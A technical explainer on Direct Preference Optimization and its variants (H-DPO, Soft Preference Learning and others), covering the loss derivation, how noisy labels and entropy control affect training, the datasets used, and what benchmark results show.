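# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization that control entropy, set adaptive margins or penalise uncertain labels

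## How DPO works, and what its variants change

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a large language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function and needs no sampling from the model during training.

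DPO's early results were good enough for it to catch on. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, though Rafailov and colleagues tested nothing larger than 6 billion parameters. Open models such as Olmo 3 still used DPO in late 2025. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one, since most large laboratories have the resources to use methods that can produce better results. Lambert also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the base model and the data, which is a reason for caution when a variant wins by a point or two.

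### From a pair of answers to a loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l (l for "loser"). The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability it assigns to the whole answer y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually taken after fine-tuning on good example answers.

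Learning from pairs takes an assumption about how quality turns into choices. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 tool from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. The win rates depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them.

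The other ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximises:

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. β sets the strength of the penalty.

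This objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β,

which is the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If that denominator were a probability distribution, the average would itself be a KL divergence, with its minimum where the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

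Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

and it depends on the prompt and the reward but not on π. The best policy for reward r is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If a prompt has just two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0, then setting β = 1 raises the better answer's probability from 50% to 73%. Setting β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, raises it above 99.99%.

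Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the sum by reading the solution backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same term β · log Z(x). It cancels. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the answer. The difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's implicit reward is the reward margin:

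ρ = β · [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The model's implicit rewards give the chosen answer a probability σ(ρ) of being preferred to the rejected one. Maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(ρ), which training averages over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward in this implicit form loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and exactly one reward in each such family has this form.

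DPO's loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimal policy, but no model can reach it exactly, and short of it the two lead to different policies. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that DPO's loss corresponds to the forward KL divergence, from the optimal policy to the trained one, whereas the RLHF objective contains the reverse. Minimising forward KL spreads probability over everything the target covers, while minimising reverse KL concentrates it on a main peak. Arguments about how varied a DPO model's answers should be often start from the reverse divergence in the objective, so they apply only partly to the actual loss.

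Because the loss contains only the margin, a policy can widen ρ while the probability of the chosen answer falls, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Lambert points to a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model where this happened.

### What the gradient does with a wrong label

The slope of −log σ(ρ) with respect to ρ is −σ(−ρ). The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's log-probabilities move, and the gradient for one pair is

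−β · σ(−ρ) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. (The derivation in the DPO paper's appendix has the two answers swapped inside σ; the formula in the main text is correct.) The size of the update is β · σ(−ρ) times the length of the bracket. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so ρ is 0 and σ(−ρ) is 0.5 for every pair. As training continues, σ(−ρ) gets close to 0 for pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 for pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

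Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength, and with clean labels it is one, because it gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. In their experiments, a version without the weighting could make the model's output degenerate. But σ(−ρ) measures disagreement between the model and the label, so it is also large when the model is right and the label is wrong. For a pair that the model has learned to rank correctly with a margin of 2, the factor is σ(−2) = 0.12 if the label is right. If the label is reversed, ρ = −2 and the factor is 0.88. The wrong label gets over seven times the weight of the right one, and the ratio grows as the model improves. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting labels during training, starts from the observation that a flipped pair puts the labelling error directly into the policy's gradient.

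*FocalPO* (2025) counters DPO's weighting with an extra factor that gives the most weight to pairs with margins close to zero and less to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. This protects against bad labels, but it also means the model learns less from pairs that are correctly labelled but hard. The value of ρ alone doesn't show whether a pair is mislabelled or hard, and much of the disagreement among the variants is about which is more likely when the margin is large and negative.

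### One form for the variants

Most of the variants fit one formula for the loss of a single pair:

−w · log σ(ρ − m).

Here w is the pair weight, m is the target margin, and ρ contains β. All three of w, m and β may vary between pairs, and DPO is the case w = 1, m = 0 with a single β for all pairs. If w and m are held constant when computing the gradient, which requires a stop-gradient where they depend on the model, the update has size β · w · σ(m − ρ).

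Take a pair with ρ = 1. With m = 0 the factor σ(m − ρ) is 0.27. Raising the target margin to 1 lifts it to 0.50, the value an untouched pair has under plain DPO, because the pair now sits exactly at its target. Lowering the margin to −1 cuts the factor to 0.12. At this point a smaller weight would do almost the same job, since w = 0.5 gives 0.13. Elsewhere the two differ a good deal, as the values of w · σ(m − ρ) show:

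| Reward margin ρ | DPO (m = 0, w = 1) | m = 1, w = 1 | m = −1, w = 1 | m = 0, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weight w scales a pair's update by the same proportion however the model ranks the pair, whereas the margin m moves the point at which the update fades and barely affects pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label. Lowering m for doubtful pairs therefore gives little protection against a flipped label once the model strongly favours the other response, but lowering w still reduces that label's effect.

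A larger β makes the early updates bigger, but they shrink sooner. At the start of training, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the update from 0.05 to 0.10. Once the policy has shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 10 relative to the reference model, the same doubling raises the margin ρ from 1 to 2, and the update barely changes, going from 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 to 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024.

Methods that control entropy change the KL penalty, but they still fit the formula. Their loss is equivalent to rescaling β and adding a margin that depends on how much more likely the reference model is to produce one answer than the other. Methods that allow for a known rate of wrong labels need two terms, one for each possible ordering of the two answers.

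### Three complaints

The variants respond to three criticisms of DPO. One is that β controls too many things. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that the KL penalty is a cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy ties the policy to the reference model, and the entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over answers. β multiplies both, so a developer cannot make answers more focused or more varied without also changing how closely the policy follows the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes that β is also the scale in the loss that converts log-ratios into preference probabilities.

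Another complaint is that DPO treats strong and weak preferences alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the example of an annotator who rejects a toxic answer outright and, on the next pair, finds one answer only slightly better. In both cases, the label given to DPO records only which answer the annotator preferred. In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can represent strength, since a larger difference in reward means that more annotators would agree. But most datasets have one label per pair, which cannot show whether 55% or 95% of annotators would have chosen the same answer. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength. If two answers differed only by a typing error, nearly everyone would prefer the one without it, but few would feel strongly about the choice.

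The last complaint is that DPO treats every label as correct. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the margin at which DPO settles for an idealised model that can fit each pair separately. This margin is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the recorded label favours the first answer. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer that answer. With clean labels, the margin settles at log 9, about 2.2. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, q drops to 0.74 and the margin to about 1.05. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) treats the special case in which one answer is certainly better. In that case, DPO's predicted probability for that answer settles at 1 minus the flip rate instead of at 1.

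In both calculations, random flips shrink the margin but don't change its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But real training usually has only one label per pair, not many to average over, and a large model trained for long enough can fit that label even if it is wrong.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also lists distinguishability and noise among DPO's data-quality problems. The remedies for these two problems can conflict, because a method that accounts for preference strength makes some pairs count for more, and if its measure of strength is noisy, some of those pairs will be mislabelled.

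### The recurring datasets and tests

Two datasets supply most of the preference pairs in this literature. One is machine-labelled and comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 saw the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a written reason for each score. The scores make the dataset attractive for methods that need to know how strongly one answer is preferred as well as which one. To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing, since ties were allowed. The students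 agreed with one another slightly less often, so much of the disagreement probably reflects taste and close calls rather than errors.

A preference pair uses two of the four scored answers, and the choice of which two matters a great deal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained the same base model with DPO on pairs chosen by different rules. On AlpacaEval 2, a test described below, UltraFeedback's original pairs added 3.0 percentage points to the base model's 8.3%, while pairs chosen by a rule called DeltaQwen added 31.6. DPO variants seldom differ by nearly that much, so a comparison between two losses means little unless both used the same pairs.

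Anthropic-HH (for "helpful and harmless") has human labels. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes, crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest ones. They gave the rest equal weight, which margin methods are designed to avoid.

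Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on a choice where guessing would give 50% agreement. The researchers make mistakes too, so the flip rate isn't simply the remaining 37%. If both groups erred independently and equally often, an error rate of about 25% each would produce the observed agreement. Either way, the assumption that labels are correct is far from true for this dataset.

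Most testing also relies on model judges. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge is biased towards long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model itself scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. With the same changes in prompt, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between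 anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues filtered them from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A judge model such as GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own solution, then rates the tested model's answer against one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped, and the score comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the 1,000 verdicts. Most of the prompts involve technical problem-solving, so a model that improves on Arena-Hard may not improve by the same amount on AlpacaEval 2.

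Much of the evidence for the variants is circular, because GPT-4 labels the training pairs in UltraFeedback and a closely related model grades the results. A method that reproduces GPT-4's preferences more closely will score higher whether or not people would agree. The tests can also miss what some variants are designed to change. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, generated its AlpacaEval answers with top-p sampling at 0.1, which keeps only the most likely next words, often just one. Under such settings, a model that spreads its probability widely can produce nearly the same text as one that concentrates it.

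## H-DPO: lowering the entropy of the trained model

H-DPO, which Omura and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls how widely the trained model spreads its probability over answers. Earlier DPO variants adjusted this spread by changing the form of the KL penalty, for instance by using a different divergence. H-DPO keeps the penalty's two parts, entropy and cross-entropy, but weights the entropy by a number, κ. The model concentrates on fewer answers when κ is below 1 and gives more varied answers when it is above 1.

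Omura and colleagues mainly wanted the trained model to concentrate its probability on fewer outputs. Developers already sharpen models when generating text by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the log-probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before renormalising. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Values around 0.6 often give better answers than the value of 1 used in training. But a model sharpened after training is not guaranteed to remain optimal for its training objective, so Omura and colleagues built the sharpening into the objective.

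### From the KL penalty to the loss

In symbols, the split of the KL penalty is

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over those same answers. H-DPO multiplies only the entropy by κ (α in the paper), so the objective becomes

expected reward + κβ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

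Setting κ = 1 gives the usual objective. For any other value, the penalty is not a true divergence, because it isn't zero when the policy equals the reference model. With κ below 1 and no reward, the best policy is a sharpened version of the reference model.

The derivation then follows DPO's. The objective is the average, over answers from π, of r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − κβ log π(y|x). Dividing by −κβ turns this into a KL divergence to minimise, up to a constant, and the minimum is at

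π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1/κ) · exp(r(x, y)/(κβ)) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κβ · log π*(y|x) − β · log π_ref(y|x) + κβ · log Z(x).

The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as it does in DPO, and the Bradley–Terry model yields the loss for one pair:

−log σ( κβ · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)] − β · log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

H-DPO differs from DPO only in the coefficient on the policy's log-probabilities, which is κβ instead of β. This requires a tiny code change and adds no meaningful computation.

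### The two-peaked example

Omura and colleagues motivate κ below 1 with a toy problem. They fitted a single bell curve (Gaussian) to an equal mixture of two, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8, by minimising the reverse KL divergence. When the two centres were 4 units apart, the best fit was a wide curve covering both peaks and the valley between them, although textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that the fit settles on one peak. A language model that behaved like this would often write answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

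Lowering κ to 0.6 made the fitted curve narrow enough to cover only one peak. With the centres 5 units apart, κ = 0.8 was enough. At 6 units, ordinary KL fitted the curve to a single peak, but it was the wider, lower one, and reducing κ moved the fit to the taller one. Mixtures of three and four curves behaved similarly.

Unlike a single bell curve, which can have only one peak, a language model can spread its probability over many kinds of answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the mode-seeking picture depends on restrictions like the bell curve's single peak. A flexible enough model can match a target with several peaks under either direction of KL. If such a model minimised H-DPO's penalty on the first mixture with κ = 0.6, it would keep both peaks, with roughly 54% of the probability on the taller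 one instead of 50%. Moreover, DPO's actual loss corresponds to forward KL. The toy problem is therefore weak evidence about what κ does to a language model.

### A temperature on whole answers

The formula for the ideal policy is a better guide. The product π_ref^(1/κ) · exp(r/(κβ)) equals [π_ref · exp(r/β)]^(1/κ), and the expression in brackets is DPO's ideal policy before normalisation. So, for the same reward and the same β,

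π_H-DPO(y|x) ∝ π_DPO(y|x)^(1/κ).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same relation for Soft Preference Learning, which uses the split to make answers more diverse, and describe κ as a global temperature. If DPO's ideal policy gave two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, κ = 0.8 would change these to 85% and 15%, and κ = 1.2 to 76% and 24%. The effect is usually larger for long answers, because their probabilities usually differ by much more than a factor of four. If one is e^20 times as likely as another, κ = 0.8 makes it e^25 times as likely, a further factor of about 150.

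Changing β can't produce this effect for two answers with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that such answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model at any β. A κ below 1 strengthens the reference model's preference between them, and a κ above 1 weakens it.

Ordinary temperature works on one token at a time, which gives a different result from adjusting the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose, in a slightly adjusted version of an example from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), that a model can write only three texts: "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of the whole texts and rescaling them to sum to 1, as κ = 0.5 would, raises "ab" to 55%. A sampling temperature of 0.5 does the same to the first token's probabilities, which are 0.44 for "a" and 0.56 for "b", so "ab" falls to 38% even though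 it was the most likely text.

The effect of token-level temperature depends only on each next token's total probability across all possible continuations. Whole-answer sharpening also depends on how that total is divided among the continuations, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this sharpening favours tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable. As Slocum and colleagues note, it also keeps whole answers in the same order of probability, whereas token-level temperature can change that order.

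A single κ will sharpen the answer distribution much more for some prompts than for others. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies the same operation applied at generation time. They find that, for exponents close to 1, the KL divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about half the squared change in the exponent, times the variance of the answers' log-probabilities. With κ = 0.9, the exponent changes by 0.11, so the divergence is about 0.06 for a prompt whose answers' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, and about 0.6 for one where it is 10.

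All of this describes an optimum that real training doesn't reach. Omura and colleagues used β = 0.01, which means that in DPO's ideal policy a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e^100. That policy would have almost no randomness wherever rewards differ, but their trained DPO model still had an entropy of 1.32 per token. The temperature result therefore predicts the direction of κ's effect on a trained model, but not its size.

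### A margin for each pair

H-DPO also fits the general form −log σ(ρ − m). Write Δ_ref for log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], which is positive when the reference model finds the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. Adding and subtracting κβ · Δ_ref inside the loss gives

ρ = κβ · (log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)] − Δ_ref) and m = (1 − κ)β · Δ_ref.

This is DPO with κβ in place of β and a target margin for each pair. If κ is below 1, the target rises on pairs where the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and falls where it gives a lower one. Training then pushes the policy further toward answers that were already more probable under the reference model, which sharpens the policy. The target also depends on length, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Δ_ref therefore tends to be negative when the chosen answer is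 longer, which lowers the target.

Δ_ref is often negative. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured it on UltraFeedback with three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Even with the strongest, which had already gone through preference training, it was negative for about 45% of pairs. H-DPO with κ below 1 would give all of these pairs a negative margin.

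Yuan and colleagues argue that DPO already weakens its updates too early on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected answer. In their example, β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3, and training has moved the policy's own log-ratio to −1. The policy still prefers the rejected answer, but DPO's gradient factor has dropped to 0.12. With H-DPO at κ = 0.8, it would be 0.10. Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the factor to 0.73. HyPO and H-DPO therefore move the target in opposite directions on these pairs. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

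A lower target is sensible if the reference model disagrees with the label because the label is wrong, but if the reference model is the one in error, the pair needs more training. The margins in H-DPO's experiments were small, which may be why the approach did no obvious harm. With κ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, even a Δ_ref of −100 gives a margin of −0.1.

### Scores and entropy

Omura and colleagues followed the recipe for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B. They started from its fine-tuned version and trained on UltraFeedback. They changed only κ and used three random seeds per setting. They tested the models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The scores below are percentages with standard errors. To measure entropy, they generated 25 answers to each of 200 UltraFeedback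 test prompts at temperature 1 and averaged the negative log-probability per token.

| κ | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – | 1.72 |
| 1.1 | – | – | – | – | 1.48 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.40 ± 1.76 | 28.77 ± 0.45 | 31.83 ± 0.17 | 59.63 ± 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.77 ± 1.39 | 30.70 ± 0.39 | 32.37 ± 0.03 | 60.17 ± 0.34 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.83 ± 2.32 | 29.63 ± 0.45 | 32.30 ± 0.17 | 60.93 ± 0.50 | 1.11 |
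| 0.8 | 28.66 ± 1.23 | 27.77 ± 0.67 | 31.93 ± 0.19 | 59.90 ± 0.59 | 0.98 |

Entropy falls steadily as κ falls, so the control works as intended. Measures of repeated wording across answers move the same way.

The accuracy gains are less certain. The largest, 2.4 points on GSM8K at κ = 0.9, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points, and the test used only 200 problems. The clearest gains are at κ = 0.95, where HumanEval rose by 1.9 points and MMLU-Pro by 0.5, each about three times its standard error. At κ = 0.9, the MMLU-Pro gain is about twice its standard error, and the HumanEval and IFEval gains are about one and a half times theirs. At κ = 0.8, no score differs clearly from DPO's. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and testing three values of κ on four benchmarks makes it more likely that some gains are due to chance.

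The most useful control was plain DPO with β = 0.009. Because 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, this run differs from H-DPO at κ = 0.9 only in having no margin. H-DPO scored higher on every test, by 3.7 points on GSM8K, 3.3 on HumanEval, 0.4 on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on IFEval. Omura and colleagues conclude that tuning β cannot replace tuning κ. The rewritten loss implies, more specifically, that whatever H-DPO gained here came from the margins. But cutting β by a tenth also lowered plain DPO's HumanEval score by 2.4 points, a large drop for such a small change, which suggests that runs vary more than the standard errors imply.

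These scores come from sampling at temperature 0 or 0.1, where the model nearly always writes its top-ranked token. Less randomness at test time therefore can't explain the gains, so training must have changed which tokens rank first. Whole-answer sharpening can do that, as in the two-token example, where squaring changes the top-ranked first token from "b" to "a". But κ = 0.9 is far milder than squaring and would leave "b" ranked first, so this effect would change the top token only when the leading tokens are nearly tied.

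A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and Anthropic-HH, with mixed results. IFEval rose from 22.60 to 23.67 at κ = 0.9, well outside the spread. MMLU-Pro hardly changed, and GSM8K rose slightly at κ = 0.95 but fell at 0.9. HumanEval fell from 2.73 to 0.73 and 0.57 at the two settings, though the standard error for DPO was 1.43. The model is so weak at programming that these scores are little evidence of the method's effect on code.

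### More variety at the same accuracy

Omura and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature on MMLU-Pro. As expected, models trained with a lower κ lost less accuracy as the temperature rose, since they started with less entropy. But at the same accuracy, they had higher entropy than models trained with a higher κ. So if the developer raises the temperature, a model trained to be less varied can give more varied answers than a DPO model of equal accuracy.

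Raising the sampling temperature doesn't fully undo a lower κ, because a lower κ sharpens the distribution over whole answers, while a higher temperature flattens the distribution over individual tokens. In the two-token example, squaring the probabilities of the whole texts and then sampling at temperature 2 raises "ab" from 44% to 53%. The sharpening moves probability towards the most likely complete answers, and the higher temperature restores variety among tokens without fully reversing that shift. If the most likely answers are also the better ones, the result is more variety for the same accuracy. This explanation fits the MMLU-Pro curves, which would coincide if a higher temperature undid a lower κ, but the experiments don't separate it from other effects of the margins on what the model learned.

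### Many attempts at one problem

Variety is most useful when someone can check the answers, for example by running code against tests. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is about 63%. Omura and colleagues estimated pass@k from 200 answers per problem.

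On GSM8K, lower κ gave better pass@k overall. Plain DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5 for most values of k, while the κ = 0.8 model did best at temperature 1 when k was large. On HumanEval, by contrast, models with κ below 1 were about level with DPO when many samples were drawn, and beyond 100 samples κ = 1.1 did better than both.

For a single problem, the temperature that gives the best chance of success on one attempt also gives the best chance on 100, because 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p. Slocum and colleagues also made this point, and Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, builds on it to show that any rise in the best temperature with more attempts must come from differences between problems. Suppose that more spread lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 60% to 50% and raises it on a hard one from 0.1% to 1%. Average pass@1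 drops from 30% to about 26%, but average pass@100 rises from 55% to 82%, because the model still almost always solves the easy problem within 100 attempts.

Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if raising the temperature always helps harder problems proportionally more (or hurts them less) and each curve of accuracy against temperature has a single peak. Without those conditions, it can fall. In practice, the best temperature often rises with k. For Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, it was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

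HumanEval with over 100 samples fits this account. DPO performed best there at temperature 1 and much worse above it, so raising the temperature further could not add useful variety. Training with κ = 1.1 could, because it raised the entropy at temperature 1 from 1.32 to 1.48. On GSM8K, DPO performed best well below temperature 1, which suggests that too little variety was not its main problem. Success rates for individual problems would test this explanation more directly than benchmark averages.

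A good pass@k also doesn't guarantee good results when nobody can check the answers and the developer takes a majority vote instead. Suppose three different solutions reach the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, while one wrong solution has probability 0.3. The correct answer wins the vote, 0.6 to 0.3, but if every solution's probability is raised to the fourth power, the wrong answer wins. When Yang and colleagues tested sharpening of that strength, without H-DPO, majority-vote accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. H-DPO's strongest setting, κ = 0.8, corresponds to an exponent of only 1.25, which would leave the correct answer well ahead in this example, but Omura and colleagues did not test voting.

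*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), a later paper, maximises entropy directly, while requiring the policy to earn at least as much reward as the RLHF policy and stay at least as close to the reference model as that policy does. Its solution has the same form as H-DPO's ideal policy with κ above 1. The exponent on the reference model is therefore below 1, which flattens the reference model's distribution, whereas H-DPO's best settings sharpened it.

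## Soft Preference Learning and EntroPO: keeping outputs diverse

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) has the same loss as H-DPO but the opposite purpose. Slocum and colleagues set κ above 1 to make answers more varied, mainly for two uses. A model that millions of people consult could reflect the range of their opinions instead of always giving the majority's, and a model that gets many attempts at a hard problem could try different approaches.

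### From votes to probabilities

Slocum and colleagues analyse preference training with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer y to answer y′, and the rest prefer y′. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these votes exactly has σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = p, so exp(r(y) − r(y′)) equals the odds p/(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for DPO's ideal policy gives

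π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β makes the answer preferred by a minority of raters very unlikely. Developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, DPO's ideal policy favours the majority's answer by 4^10, or about a million, to 1.

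SPL's ideal policy has smaller exponents:

π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]^(1/κ) · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(κβ)).

For the same 80/20 split, with β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, this gives:

| κ | Entropy weight (κβ) | Odds for the majority's answer | Share of the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | about 297,000 to 1 | 0.0003% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | about 104,000 to 1 | 0.001% |
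| 2 | 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

Doubling the entropy weight still leaves the minority's answer with a probability of one in a thousand. Proportional representation requires an entropy weight of 1, which means κ = 10 at this β.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of minority views, which is slightly confusing because a stronger penalty makes the odds less extreme, and without any penalty the best policy would always give the majority's answer. Plain DPO with β = 1 would also turn 4-to-1 votes into 4-to-1 odds, but it keeps the reference model's leanings at full strength. If the reference model favoured the minority's answer by 100 to 1, DPO with β = 1 would still favour it by 25 to 1. SPL with κ = 10 and β = 0.1 takes the tenth root of the reference model's odds, so it would favour the majority's answer by about 2.5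 to 1. The main argument for SPL is that it can preserve the split among raters without also preserving the reference model's bias.

The result also assumes that the training data show how raters' preferences are split. If each pair has only one label, a model has to generalise across similar prompts to learn that raters disagree.

### Minority views and mistaken labels

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that quality falls when κ is high, and that SPL works best between DPO and proportional representation. They suggest that label noise may be one reason. Much of the disagreement among raters of Anthropic-HH may be random error. If the 20% in the example are mistakes, a policy that reproduces the split gives the worse answer one time in five. DPO behaves more like a majority vote, which removes the mistakes.

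Votes alone can't show whether 20% of raters hold a different view or whether everyone agrees and 20% of the labels are flipped. SPL preserves the 20% in both cases, so it can preserve labelling errors. Methods that correct labels the model contradicts may instead erase a real minority view.

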